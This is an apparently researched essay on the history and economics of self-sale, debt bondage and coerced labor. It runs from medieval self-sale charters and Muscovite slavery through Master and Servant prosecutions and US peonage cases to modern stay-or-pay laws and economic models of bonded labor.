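The Christian writers were usually attacking a government. Victor of Vita described a famine in Vandal North Africa so severe that people trying to sell themselves found no buyers, and he presented it as God's punishment for the Vandals' persecution of Catholics. Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, mentioned self-sale in only one famine, that of 585, and placed it among accounts of murders, a rebellion and a bishop's beheading. Rio accepts that famines led people to sell themselves. She argues that these writers mentioned it when they wanted to show a world in disorder, so a cluster of such passages in the fifth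 and sixth centuries does not prove that self-sale became more common then.

Legal documents are her main evidence for what people agreed to. Few original contracts survive from before the eleventh century, but scribes kept collections of model documents, called formulae, to copy when a client needed one. A seventh-century model from Visigothic Spain states that the law forbids people to lower their own status, but that a person in need should have the power "either to better or depress his status as he judges fit".

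The models from Angers, in western France, include loans for which the borrower became unfree until he repaid. Some borrowers promised to work only a certain number of days a week, and one man pledged half of his free status. The work was the lender's return and did not reduce the debt, so the borrower still had to repay the whole sum to become free. A man who kept some days for himself had a better chance of earning it than one who worked for the lender all week. Rio suspects that many borrowers never repaid and that some never meant to, because calling a self-sale a loan may have helped them get better terms.

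Most models give poverty as the reason. Rio doubts that this describes every seller, since people supposedly in the same position got very different deals. In two models from Sens, south-east of Paris, men say that hunger threatens them, but one sells himself while the other borrows in return for labor, with no mention of losing his freedom. In two Spanish models, one poor man sells himself while the other gets land to farm in return for a tenth of the produce. A couple in the Angers collection who sold themselves had owned land. A claim of poverty could make a lord look charitable and discourage relatives from challenging the sale.

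According to a document kept by the abbey of Farfa in central Italy, a man called Ubaldinus gave himself and his property to the abbey in 772 and agreed to serve it. In return he was to have clothes and shoes "as the other brothers do". If he tried to leave, he owed 20 solidi (gold coins).

Ubaldinus gave the abbey his labor, all his property and his freedom to leave. In return, the abbey clothed him, and presumably fed and housed him, for as long as he served. He seems to have wanted the monks to treat him more like one of themselves than like a servant. Because he had already handed over his property, he probably could not have paid the 20 solidi fine for leaving without his relatives' help.

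Others got better terms from the same abbey.

| Who and when | What they gave Farfa | What they kept or received |
|---|---|---|
| Ubaldinus, 772 | Himself, his property and his service | Clothes and shoes; a fine of 20 solidi if he left |
| A wealthy widow and her daughter, 778 | Themselves and a large amount of property, including a church | No promise of service and no fine; Rio suggests they wanted legal representation |
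| A miller, 788 | Himself, to work at the abbey's mill | Half of the mill's revenue and the right to decide who got his property when he died |
| A landowner, 1004 | Himself as a *servus* (the Latin word for a slave or serf), land and half of his movable goods | The other half of his movable goods |

A scribe in Lucca, Italy, once wrote by mistake that a man was giving himself to a church along with his property, and had to draw up a new charter. Rio concludes that people who gave themselves away did not always see this as different in kind from giving land. She describes free status as something people could trade, like a field or a vineyard, for food, protection or a position.

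### Were these sales only famine and force?

Rio sets out to correct an older reading of self-sale as a sign of misery or force. In *Entering and Exiting Slavery*, a guide for teachers, Barker notes that self-sale in premodern societies was usually associated with famine, desperate poverty and criticism of rulers. Some French historians went further and took the eleventh-century records of the abbey of Marmoutier, on the Loire, as evidence that free peasants were losing their freedom en masse around the year 1000. The records contain 65 cases of people giving themselves to the monks.

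Dominique Barthélemy found that the people behind some of the Marmoutier agreements were skilled workers and men taking up administrative posts, who had sometimes bargained hard. Rio extends his argument back several centuries. Better record-keeping, rather than a social catastrophe, explains why so many cases appear in the eleventh century.

Rio's evidence shows that bargaining was possible, but not how often it happened. Model documents do not record how many clients used them. Most of the surviving agreements with named people involve churches, which kept archives, and someone who gave a monastery land had more reason to want a written record than someone who traded himself for a sack of grain. The poorest sellers are therefore the least likely to appear. Rio accepts that some people made bad deals, and the documents fit a pattern in which those who brought land or a skill got good terms.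 People with neither had little to bargain with, and the older reading may describe their situation fairly well.

Rio is also less optimistic about the next generation. The children of self-sellers were born unfree and had weaker grounds for negotiating, and some families at Marmoutier later fought the monastery over what they owed. A Frankish law of 819 limited the harm by confirming that children born before their father gave up his freedom remained free. In England around 1050, a woman freed people "whose heads she took in exchange for food in those evil days", and included their children "born and unborn". Rio suggests that the families may have bargained for this when they first gave up their freedom.

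Other rulers made it easier to regain freedom. A Visigothic law had held that a person who willingly submitted to slavery did not deserve to be free, but in the late seventh century King Erwig added that people who had sold themselves could regain full freedom if they or their families repaid the price. Under Lombard law, a master could normally defeat a claim to freedom by showing thirty years of service, but in 755 King Aistulf ruled that this defence did not apply against people who had entered someone's service out of goodwill.

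### Serving for the interest in Muscovy

Russians sold themselves into slavery on a large scale in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Richard Hellie's *Slavery in Russia, 1450–1725* (1982), the standard history, describes several kinds of slave. By the late sixteenth century, the most common were limited-contract slaves, who had signed a document called a *kabala*.

Formally, a *kabala* was a loan, usually for one year. The borrower worked in the lender's household instead of paying interest. If he borrowed 5 rubles, he still owed 5 rubles after a year of full-time work and had earned no wages to repay the debt. Unless a relative or a new master repaid the loan, he defaulted and became the lender's slave. The Angers borrowers' debts did not shrink either, but some of them had days to themselves. A *kabala* borrower had no reason to work harder, because extra effort did not bring him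 closer to freedom.

A decree of 1597 took away the borrower's right to repay. In exchange, his bondage ended when his owner died and could not pass to the owner's heirs. The loan thus became the price of the borrower's service for the rest of the owner's life. A man who sold himself to an elderly owner might be free in a year or two, while one who chose a young owner could serve until his own death.

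In Muscovy, many freed slaves sold themselves again, often to their dead owner's heirs. Hellie saw slavery there largely as a form of poor relief, in a country that offered the destitute little else. But in the famine of 1601–03, owners turned slaves out rather than feed them, and the government decreed that slaves abandoned this way could have their freedom. Household slaves also paid no taxes, which made slavery more attractive to poor taxpayers. Peter the Great removed that advantage in the 1720s by putting household slaves on the tax rolls with the serfs.

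### Comparing the limits on servitude

| Rule | What ended the service | Did work lower the price of freedom? | Who remained bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammurabi, section 117 | The fourth year | No price to pay | Anyone whose creditor ignored the law |
| Exodus 21 | The seventh year | No price to pay | Men who would not leave a wife and children |
| Leviticus 25 | The Jubilee, or redemption | Yes, every year | People without relatives who could pay, if the Jubilee was far off |
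| Erwig's law | Repayment by the seller or family | No | Families that could not raise the full price |
| Muscovy after 1597 | The owner's death | No right to buy freedom | Slaves whose owners outlived them |

A fixed term protected people best, because it did not require them to have money or relatives. It also limited how much they could borrow. The worker in the previous section's example had 25 a year left after his keep, and his employer charged 20 percent interest. When the loan was made, three years of his service would be worth about 53 to a lender, six years about 83, and service for life up to 125. A lender who expected the courts to enforce a three-year limit would therefore lend him no more than about 53 on his labor alone.

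Redemption by relatives made lenders more willing to lend, since they got either the labor or their money back. It was less reliable in a famine, which usually struck the whole family at once. Relatives who could have paid in an ordinary year might be trying to sell themselves too.

Because the servant was released only when the lender died, the lender lost little and his heirs bore the loss. Nobody had to provide for the freed servant, whereas Deuteronomy required masters to provide for servants they released.

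Some lawmakers expected limits to deter lenders and buyers. Deuteronomy 15 also cancels debts every seventh year, and warns Israelites not to refuse a poor neighbor because that year is near. In 864 Charles the Bald, king of the West Franks, issued the Edict of Pîtres, which let people who had sold themselves in a famine buy their freedom on favorable terms and barred anyone from selling them abroad. He foresaw that some rich men would not pay for a starving man unless they could keep him forever. He quoted to them, without threatening a fine, the First Letter of John, which asks how the love of God can dwell in someone who has wealth and shuts out a brother in need.

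## How service contracts were enforced, and how enforcement was withdrawn

A promise to work binds a person only if somebody punishes them for leaving. The monks of Farfa wrote a fine of 20 gold coins into their agreement with Ubaldinus, but most people who sold their labor in advance owned nothing that a court could take. Masters and governments instead punished runaways with extra service, whipping or jail, and often punished anyone who gave them a new job.

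### Added time, passes and pursuit

Colonial American courts punished runaway servants by lengthening their terms. From the 1660s a Maryland servant owed ten extra days for every day of absence, while a Pennsylvania law of 1700 set the rate at five. If the eighteen-year-old from London had run away from a Maryland farm for two weeks, he would have owed 140 extra days on his return, and a court could add more for the cost of catching him. A day-for-day penalty would have deterred few people, because a servant who escaped for good gained years of freedom.

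Masters first had to catch runaways, so they advertised in newspapers, describing a servant's clothes, scars and accent, and offered rewards. Several colonies required servants to carry a pass when they traveled and fined people who sheltered runaways.

After the British Empire abolished slavery, its colonies applied similar laws to wage workers and Indian immigrants. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) cites historians who found that every former slave colony passed more such laws and prosecuted more workers under them. In Mauritius, a worker lost two days' pay for each day of absence. From 1867 the colony also made Indians who had finished their indentures carry a ticket with their photograph, and the police arrested people without one as vagrants.

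India had such laws too. Under an 1859 law, a magistrate could order workers who had taken an advance to do the work or repay the money, and jail them for up to three months if they did neither. In Assam, an 1865 law let tea planters arrest runaways themselves, without a warrant.

### Jail for quitting in industrial Britain

Until 1875, Britain jailed wage workers for quitting before their contracts ended. Its medieval and Tudor labor laws applied most clearly to farm workers, so Parliament passed a series of acts extending criminal punishment to the new industries, as Naidu and Yuchtman explain in the *Web Appendix to "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, a magistrate could sentence a worker who quit early to up to three months of hard labor. Steinfeld and Engerman note that workers could also be sent to a house of correction for disobedience, careless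 work or leaving before the end of the day. An employer who broke the contract faced only a civil claim.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied when employers used this power. They collected yearly counts of prosecutions in the districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875, when employers brought about 10,000 cases a year. Because many other things change between good and bad years for trade, they used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which affected some districts much more than others. When the price of iron rose, for example, employers in iron districts wanted more workers, while employers in cotton towns had no such reason to hire.

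Higher prices in all three industries led to more prosecutions where those industries were concentrated. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a miner earns 20 shillings a week and has 26 weeks left on his contract when another mine offers him 25. Moving would gain him 130 shillings. If his employer has him jailed for twelve weeks and he then returns to his old job, he loses 240 shillings in wages. Counting only the money, he should move if he thinks the chance of jail is below about 35 percent. If the other mine offers 30 shillings, the threshold rises to 52 percent. In a boom, more miners risk leaving, and employers are more anxious to get them back.

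Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the published results and then varied the method. The findings held up in half of their checks. They were sensitive to comparing breach of contract with other kinds of prosecution, so a boom may partly have raised prosecutions of every kind. They were also sensitive to letting each region vary separately from year to year. Holding up in half of the checks is fairly ordinary. In *The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2024), the same group tested 17 articles from that journal and found that on average 46 percent of the checks gave a significant result.

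Parliament ended criminal punishment for ordinary breaches of contract in 1875, after a long trade union campaign and eight years after many urban workers had gained the vote. Wages then rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and wages there responded more strongly to changes in the demand for labor. So the threat of jail seems to have kept wages down, particularly in booms.

Naidu and Yuchtman interpret the old system as a kind of insurance. A worker who could not leave in good years could credibly promise to stay, and in return his employer might pay him steadily in bad years. Their evidence on wages fits this, but it would also fit employers using jail to avoid matching better offers. The insurance explanation holds only if workers gained something in slumps and had a real chance to refuse the bargain.

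Britain restricted quitting again during the First World War. Steinfeld and Engerman report that a munitions worker who left without permission had to go six weeks without work.

### Fines for hiring another planter's worker

After the American Civil War, cotton and sugar planters had to compete for workers they had previously owned. One Louisiana planter complained that by outbidding each other, planters had put themselves at the mercy of their "agricultural servants". Each planter gained by hiring away a neighbor's workers, but planters as a group lost when everyone did it.

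Southern legislatures passed laws against "enticement", which meant hiring a worker who was already under contract to somebody else. The idea went back to the English Statute of Labourers of 1351, but by the 1850s enticement was only a minor civil wrong in the United States. Naidu reports that every former Confederate state except Tennessee made it a crime again after the war. The laws punished employers, most of whom were white and could afford to pay a fine. Raising a fine from $100 to $1,000 would matter to a planter, but it made little difference to a poor Black worker, who could rarely pay any fine.

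Naidu describes several cases that show how the laws worked:

- In 1885 Dan Ellington left an Alabama farmer named Ivey months before his contract ended and went to work for William Tarpley. Tarpley said he had not known about the contract. The state's highest court ruled that ignorance was no defense.
- In 1890 a South Carolina judge explained that a sharecropper who worked under an employer's direction counted as a servant, so anyone who lured him away broke the law.
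- In 1911 John Bridges left an employer near Wake Forest, North Carolina, after a dispute over wages. The employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.
- In 1923 an Arkansas plantation company paid two planters for the right to employ their sharecropper, Dan Hutson. The planters denied that taking the money meant they had consented, and the state's highest court upheld the company's conviction.

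Hutson's new employer had tried something similar to the practice of rival estates in Yucatán, which bought workers' debts. In Arkansas, even paying the debt might not protect an employer from prosecution.

To measure the effect, Naidu used the work histories of 172 Black tenants in Jefferson County, Arkansas. A government survey in the 1930s had recorded their position in each earlier year and whether they had moved. He also compared farm wages across states and years, and the 1940 earnings of workers who had lived under different laws. Raising the fine by $13, or about 10 percent, made Black sharecroppers 12 percent less likely to move. It also lowered daily farm wages by one cent and the yearly gain in pay from experience by 0.6 percent.

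Workers without contracts were also worse off, although the laws did not cover them. Employers could not always tell who was already under contract, so a higher fine made them less willing to offer anyone a job. Sharecropping also became less attractive when it was harder to leave, so planters could pay day laborers less.

The effect on the return to experience was potentially much larger than the effect on daily wages. A worker who lost 0.6 percent a year for twenty years would end up earning about 11 percent less than he otherwise would, which is a lot to attribute to a $13 change in a fine. The Arkansas evidence also comes from a single county where the fine changed only twice in the period, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

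Historians have disagreed about how effectively such laws kept people in place. W. E. B. Du Bois called the South "simply an armed camp for intimidating black folk", while the economic historian Gavin Wright wrote that the South was not a prison. A 1914 report on Georgia described planters losing their entire workforce overnight. Naidu's findings suggest that enticement laws slowed this movement without stopping it.

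States also tried to keep out recruiters from other states. *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War* (Bernstein 1996) describes "emigrant agent" laws that in effect banned recruitment across state lines. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1900. Georgia had such a law between 1882 and 1903, when Alabama could not have one, but the law does not seem to have directly reduced the number of people who left.

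### How American courts protected the right to quit

Mary Clark, a Black woman in Vincennes, Indiana, had agreed in 1816 to work as a housemaid for twenty years. She later asked a court to release her. Indiana's constitution banned involuntary servitude, and her master argued that her service was voluntary because she had signed. In 1821 the Indiana Supreme Court freed her. It reasoned that her request to leave showed that she no longer served willingly, whatever she had wanted in 1816. A court could award damages for a broken service contract, but it could not force her to keep working.

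The Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery and involuntary servitude across the United States in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. Congress, concerned about debt peonage in New Mexico, passed the Peonage Act of 1867, which banned "voluntary or involuntary" service to work off a debt. Anyone who held a person in peonage, or returned them to it, faced a fine and up to five years in prison.

For decades the government seldom enforced the act. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the act, and Justice Brewer explained why the debtor's original agreement did not matter. But the Court overturned the conviction of Samuel Clyatt, who had seized two men in Florida to take them back to Georgia to work off a debt. Prosecutors had charged him with returning the men to peonage but had not shown that they had been peons before.

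Southern states could no longer openly jail people for leaving a job while they owed their employer money, so Alabama described the offence as fraud. Its law made it a crime to take an advance on a labor contract while intending to cheat the employer. At first prosecutors had to prove this intention, which was difficult. In 1903 the legislature made leaving without repaying the advance enough evidence to convict.

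Lonzo Bailey, a farm worker, agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month and received a $15 advance, according to Quimbee's *Bailey v. State of Alabama*. The company was to deduct the advance from his wages in equal monthly installments, leaving him $10.75 a month. He left after about a month without returning the money, and a jury convicted him. Since he could not pay the fine and court costs, his sentence came to 136 days of hard labor.

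Under this law, an honest worker who later changed his mind looked the same as a swindler, because both had signed, taken the money, left and failed to repay. A separate Alabama rule of evidence barred a defendant from testifying about motives he had never told anyone, so Bailey could not tell the jury that he had meant to stay all year. Reed College's *Close Reading*, an analysis of the case, argues that every worker who was thinking of quitting faced the threat of conviction.

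In 1911 the Supreme Court struck down the Alabama law by seven votes to two in *Bailey v. Alabama*. According to the official summary of the case, a law presented as punishing fraud is unconstitutional if its "natural and inevitable purpose" is to punish people for breaking labor contracts. Alabama had pointed out that jurors remained free to acquit. The Court answered that the law had to be judged by what it allowed, and it allowed jurors to convict without any other evidence of fraud.

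Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that breaking a contract was wrong, and that adding a criminal penalty to the civil one only gave people a stronger reason to do right. The majority's position is stronger because Alabama's penalty applied specifically to labor, and a worker in jail could not look for a better job.

Alabama also used the Amendment's exception for crime. When a convicted person could not pay a fine, an employer could pay it and have the person work off the amount. Leaving early was another crime, punished by another fine. Ed Rivers, convicted of petty theft, owed $58.75 in fines and costs, and agreed to work for J. A. Reynolds for almost ten months at $6 a month. He left after about a month. A court fined him one cent and charged him $87.05 in costs, which a second employer paid in return for fourteen and a half months of work.

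After a month of work, Rivers owed more than when he started. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the Supreme Court ruled that this was peonage, because Rivers was working for a private employer under a contract rather than serving a sentence for the state. Justice William Day described the convict as chained to "an ever-turning wheel of servitude". Holmes agreed this time. He thought people with little foresight would accept anything that relieved their immediate troubles, even if it made things worse later.

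The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* notes that peonage continued in many Southern states for decades after these rulings. Georgia kept a law much like Alabama's until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1942. Florida had passed its own version after *Bailey*, and a court used it to sentence James Pollock to a $100 fine or sixty days in jail for leaving his job after taking a $5 advance. Pollock had pleaded guilty, so no jury used the presumption of fraud against him. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction in *Pollock v. Williams* in 1944, because the presumption could have frightened him into the plea.

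A Supreme Court ruling did little to help a worker who had never heard of it and faced a local sheriff. Federal prosecutors also lost cases when they could not prove that the victim owed a debt. In December 1941, the Justice Department told them to bring charges of involuntary servitude whether or not the victim owed one. The enticement laws also outlasted *Bailey*, which protected workers who left but not the employers who hired them. Hutson's new employer was convicted twelve years after that ruling.

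Colonial governments kept penal sanctions, the criminal punishments for breaking a labor contract, longer than Britain did at home. In 1939 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention to abolish them gradually for Indigenous workers, and in 1955 it adopted another that called for abolishing them immediately.

### Debt without jail

An employer can still sue a worker who breaks a contract, usually for the cost of finding a replacement. Courts in Britain and the United States will not order the worker back to the job, although they sometimes stop a person from working for a competitor. In 1852 an English court barred the opera singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival theater because she had promised to sing only for the manager Benjamin Lumley. Lumley also sued the rival manager for luring her away, and won a ruling that he could claim damages. Enticement survives in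 modern law in this form, so an employer who persuades someone to break a contract may have to pay damages but doesn't usually face a fine.

Damages could compel work as effectively as jail if the rules favored employers enough. In a hypothetical example from Steinfeld and Engerman, employers could collect double damages, take them out of a worker's future wages and hold the next employer responsible for the debt. A worker in that position would find it very hard to leave. American law now limits most of these powers.

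Most states stopped jailing people for ordinary debts in the first half of the nineteenth century. Since 1970, federal law has generally barred creditors from taking more than a quarter of a worker's pay after tax, or any of it if the worker earns $217.50 a week or less. It also forbids employers to fire someone because a creditor is collecting one debt from their wages.

The indebted worker in the earlier example earned 70 a year and owed 100 at 20 percent interest. Under a one-quarter limit, he would lose at most 17.5 a year and keep at least 52.5, which is enough to live on. But interest would add 20 a year, so if it continued at that rate, he would never finish paying. The limit protects his living standard and lets him change jobs, but he would need bankruptcy to end the debt.

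Modern American bankruptcy law dates from 1898. In *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934), a man had borrowed $300 and signed over part of his future wages as security. The lender still claimed the wages after his bankruptcy, but the Supreme Court refused to enforce the claim, saying that earning only for a creditor was little different from not earning at all. Because bankruptcy can cancel debts, lenders have less reason to lend to people whose only security is their work, and will charge more when they do.

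### Visas, passports and "stay-or-pay" contracts

Migrant workers who quit can still lose the right to stay in the country. A tied visa lets a worker work only for the employer who sponsored them. The American H-2A farm visa works this way, and a worker who leaves must quickly find another approved employer or go home. Britain tied foreign domestic workers to one household in 2012. Since 2016 it has let them change employers, but usually only until their six-month visa runs out. In 2020 Qatar dropped its rule that migrant workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs.

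Some employers also keep workers' passports, so the workers cannot travel or easily prove their right to work. In the United States, taking someone's passport to keep them in forced labor has been a crime since 2000, punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress passed that law after the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), had limited involuntary servitude to work compelled by the use or threat of physical force or legal punishment. The same law created the crime of forced labor, which also covers threats of other serious harm and abuse of the legal process, which can include threatening to have someone deported.

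In 2019 a federal court in New York applied this law to nurses from the Philippines whose contracts required them to pay up to $25,000 if they left early. It ruled that the clause was an unenforceable penalty meant to stop them from resigning. American employers have used similar "stay-or-pay" agreements with other workers, often describing the sum as the cost of training. Workers are not jailed for breaking these agreements, but those without savings may not be able to afford to quit.

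California and New York have both passed laws against these agreements. California's law applies to contracts signed since 1 January 2026, and Mintz's *New York’s “Trapped at Work Act” Takes Effect* (2025) describes it as the broader of the two. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Trapped at Work Act on 19 December 2025, and it took effect immediately. She had objected that it was ambiguous and would ban some voluntary tuition assistance, so in February 2026 she signed amendments that suspended it for a year.

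New York's amended Trapped at Work Act takes effect "one year after it shall have become a law", according to the draft in Littler's *New York Legislature Introduces Chapter Amendment*, but lawyers disagree about when that year ends. Reed Smith's *New York amends the Trapped at Work Act to clarify employers’ obligations* counts from the original signing and gives 19 December 2026. Lada and Param (2026), in *New York Amends Trapped at Work Act*, count from the amendment and give 13 February 2027. On either reading, the ban is not yet in force.

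| | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force for contracts signed since 1 January 2026 | Due on 19 December 2026 or 13 February 2027 |
| Who it covers | Workers | Employees only |
| Enforcement | Workers can sue for their losses or $5,000, whichever is more | State fines; workers cannot sue under the act |
| Training costs | Employers may reclaim tuition for some qualifications that are useful in other jobs | A similar, narrow exception |

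New York's original act set fines of $1,000 to $5,000 for each agreement, according to Phillips Lytle (2026). Workers could not sue under the act, but could recover legal fees if they successfully defended a suit. A nurse whose employer threatened to sue would therefore have to risk going to court to benefit from that rule, or wait for the state to act.

Neither state bans every repayment. California lets an employer reclaim a signing bonus from a worker who resigns, but only if the agreement lasts no more than two years, charges no interest and reduces the sum in proportion to the time worked. Under a two-year agreement, someone who receives $6,000 and leaves after eighteen months owes $1,500. Leviticus similarly reduces the price of a servant's release according to the time served.

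## Why people accept bondage, and when a ban helps them

India banned bonded labor in 1975 and Pakistan in 1992. Supporters of such laws usually argue that bondage is degrading, or that workers do not understand what they are accepting. Opponents answer that an adult who pledges their labor must prefer it to the alternatives, so a ban takes away their best choice. The opponents' argument has four premises:

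1. The worker knows the terms and chooses whatever leaves them best off.
2. The worker chooses bondage, so bondage beats every alternative.
3. A ban removes bondage and leaves the alternatives as they were.
4. The contract harms nobody else.

If all four premises are true, a ban hurts both the worker and the lender and helps nobody. Some history supports the second. Conning and Kevane (2005), in *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, point out that a ban on indentures would have hurt poor Europeans who could not otherwise afford the voyage to America. Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, cites nineteenth-century reports from India that bonded laborers lived better than free members of their own castes. Where governments did not strictly enforce a ban, many freed laborers went back to their masters.

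The first premise was false for the men whom brokers kidnapped and sent to Cuba, and for recruits who were deceived about the terms. Genicot accepts the first two premises for the sake of argument but disputes the third. A worker's alternatives, or outside option, depend partly on how lenders and employers behave, which a ban can change.

### How bonded labor can drive out other lenders

In Genicot's model, the laborers in a village own nothing. They earn a wage only at harvest and cannot save, so they have to borrow to eat in the lean season. They can borrow from local credit institutions, where competition keeps interest rates down, or from a landlord. The landlord lends only to laborers who agree to work for him at the next harvest, and he takes repayment out of what they produce.

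The credit institutions cannot take repayment from a borrower's wages. They can only share the names of defaulters and refuse to lend to them. A laborer therefore repays only if future loans matter more to him than keeping his whole wage now.

Suppose that a year in which a laborer borrows from a credit institution and repays is worth 100 points to him, and a year without credit is worth 40. Defaulting would gain him 50 points once. He gives each year four-fifths of the weight of the year before, so losing one point in every future year matters to him as much as losing four points now. If there is no bonded labor, a laborer who defaults has no other source of credit and loses 60 points in every future year, which is as bad for him as losing 240 now. This outweighs the 50 points he would gain, so he repays, and the institutions are willing to lend.

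Now a landlord offers bonded labor worth 88 points a year to anyone who wants it, including defaulters. A laborer who defaults loses only 12 points a year, which he counts as 48, and gains 50, so he would default. The institutions foresee this and refuse to lend to him. He then chooses bondage because it gives him 88 points a year, compared with 40 without credit.

If the government bans bonded labor and enforces the ban, the laborer again loses by defaulting, so the institutions lend to him and he gets 100 points a year instead of 88. His choice of bondage was rational, but the ban still makes him better off. The landlord didn't have to match the loan, because an offer slightly above 87.5 points was enough to make the institutions withdraw.

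The result changes if the institutions do not share the names of defaulters. A borrower could then default and borrow from someone else the next year without penalty, so nobody will lend to him, with or without a ban. If bondage was worth 60 points a year to him, a ban would leave him with 40.

| | Lenders share names | Lenders do not share names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | Bondage, worth 88 | Bondage, worth 60 |
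| After the ban | A loan, worth 100 | No credit, worth 40 |
| Change for the laborer | Gains 12 a year | Loses 20 a year |

The laborer loses 20 only if the landlord offered more than he needed to. A landlord without competitors could offer barely more than 40, and the laborer would then lose almost nothing from a ban. The landlord might offer 60 if other landlords wanted the same workers, or if custom required it. In Genicot's model, lenders don't offer credit after a ban if harvest wages are too low, because laborers then have too little reason to repay.

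In her own worked example, where the harvest wage is 2, the gain is smaller. A bonded laborer consumes 0.88 each season, and after a ban he could borrow enough to consume about 0.95, or 8 percent more.

The indebted worker in the earlier example could have escaped if another lender had offered him a loan at a lower rate. Genicot's model gives one reason why nobody would. It also shows why reports that bonded laborers lived better than their free neighbors don't settle whether a ban would help them. In the example, bondage is worth more than twice as much as day labor without credit, but the free neighbors are poor partly because the landlord's offer has driven away their lenders.

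T. N. Srinivasan reached the opposite conclusion in 1989. In his model, a ban hurts bonded laborers because a borrower who defaults on a local lender can never turn to the landlord. Genicot argues that a landlord has no reason to refuse such a person. Her argument is plausible where a landlord wants workers, but a landlord might worry that someone who defaulted once would run away.

A landlord might also be unable to commit himself to the 88 points. He will then offer a defaulter barely more than 40, since the defaulter has nowhere else to go. The threat of losing credit therefore deters default again, and the institutions lend. The landlord now has to offer 100 points to attract anyone, so bondage no longer does any harm.

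But he could instead pay laborers to default. In the example, a payment worth 190 points would be enough, because defaulting gains them 50 points and loses them 240. If the landlord could still make a profit after paying this, the institutions would expect him to do it and would not lend. He would then never have to make this payment, and he could hire laborers in bondage for barely more than 40.

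A government could offer cheap loans without banning bondage, but Genicot warns that landlords would improve their terms just enough to keep other lenders out. She doesn't test the model on data, and she claims only that a ban can help in some villages. To tell whether a ban would help a particular village, a government would need to know whether lenders operate nearby, whether they can identify defaulters, and whether they stay away because of bondage.

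### Contracts that do harm only when many people sign

Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, questions the fourth premise. He generally favors letting adults make their own contracts and thinks governments interfere too often. But he argues that a single contract may harm nobody even when a general practice of such contracts harms many people.

His examples include the "yellow dog" contract, in which a worker promised not to join a union to get a job. The United States made these contracts illegal in 1932. One worker who signs has no noticeable effect on anybody else. But if every firm can demand the promise, jobs that do not require it may become scarcer or pay worse, which hurts workers who refuse to sign because they care a lot about joining a union.

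Suppose a town has 1,000 workers. Signing a bondage contract is worth 5 points to the signer and lowers everyone else's conditions by 0.01 points, which is too little for anyone to notice. Each worker wants to sign, regardless of what the others do. But if all of them sign, each gains 5 points and loses 9.99, so they would all prefer a ban.

An official who judged each contract separately would approve all 1,000, because in each case one person gains and nobody else notices a difference. Basu compares this to adding sugar to coffee one grain at a time, where a drinker cannot taste any single added grain but can easily taste a thousand.

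Basu cites Genicot's model as another case of this kind. If the landlord could take only one laborer into bondage, the village lenders would still lend to the others. They stop lending because the landlord will take anyone who defaults.

Basu argues that such a ban mainly protects the workers who do not sign. A court that treats the signer as the victim has the wrong reason for banning the contract, since a worker who knowingly accepts a dangerous job for extra pay may be better off. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that the practice as a whole makes conditions worse for others. Basu proves that this is logically possible, but says that it still has to be shown to happen in practice for each type of contract.

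Basu considers child labor the best-supported case. A poor family that keeps its child out of work loses the child's wage, but if every family does so, employers have fewer workers to choose from, and adult wages may rise enough for families to manage without the children's earnings. Basu warns that a ban could instead push children into malnutrition or prostitution, so whether it helps depends on how much adult wages rise.

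### What "voluntary" means

The free-contract argument applies only to voluntary agreements. Basu shows how hard these are to define, using his own experience of being mugged at knifepoint in Delhi in 1971. The robbers gave him a choice between his watch and his life, and he gave up the watch. His choice was sensible, but everyone would agree that he was coerced, so having a choice is not enough to make an agreement voluntary.

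He argues that the robbery was coercion because the victim had a right to both the watch and his life. To decide whether someone has been coerced, we need to know what they were entitled to before the offer, which is a moral question. Two people can agree on all the facts of a labor contract and still disagree about whether the worker was coerced, if one thinks everyone is entitled to enough to eat and the other does not.

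The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a simpler test: a worker with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if everyone else has acted within their rights. Basu answers with an example in which a laborer gains 10 points a year from trading with a merchant. A landlord offers the laborer a job on bad terms and tells the merchant that he will stop buying from him if the merchant trades with a laborer who has turned down the job.

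If the laborer refuses, he loses the trade, so he will accept a job that leaves him up to 10 points worse off than if he had never met the landlord. The landlord and the merchant each have a right to choose whom they trade with, so the job is voluntary by Nozick's test. Basu thinks we could reasonably call it coercion, because the landlord has taken away something the laborer already had.

Basu does not think unequal power alone justifies cancelling a contract. If courts routinely refused to enforce agreements between rich and poor people, the rich would stop making them, and the poor would find it harder to borrow or get work. A court can sometimes change the terms instead. The master of a ship in danger had agreed to pay a tugboat £1,000 for help, and in 1903 an English court reduced the payment to £200, so the tug was still paid.

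### Why workers with poor alternatives face more coercion

Genicot and Basu show how an employer can weaken a worker's alternatives without using force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, study employers who use force as well as pay. In their model, an employer already has a worker who owns nothing. The employer decides how much to pay if the work succeeds, how to punish failure, and how much to spend on coercion, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or influence over the local courts.

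Coercion leaves workers worse off if they refuse the job or run away. If a worker's best alternative is worth ū and the employer uses an amount of coercion g, a worker who refuses gets only ū − g. The employer can then offer terms worth only ū − g.

Each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for successful work by one unit. He pays this wage only when the work succeeds, so he saves more if the worker succeeds often. If a is the chance of success, which rises with the worker's effort, and C(g) is the cost of coercion, the employer keeps adding coercion until:

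C′(g) = a

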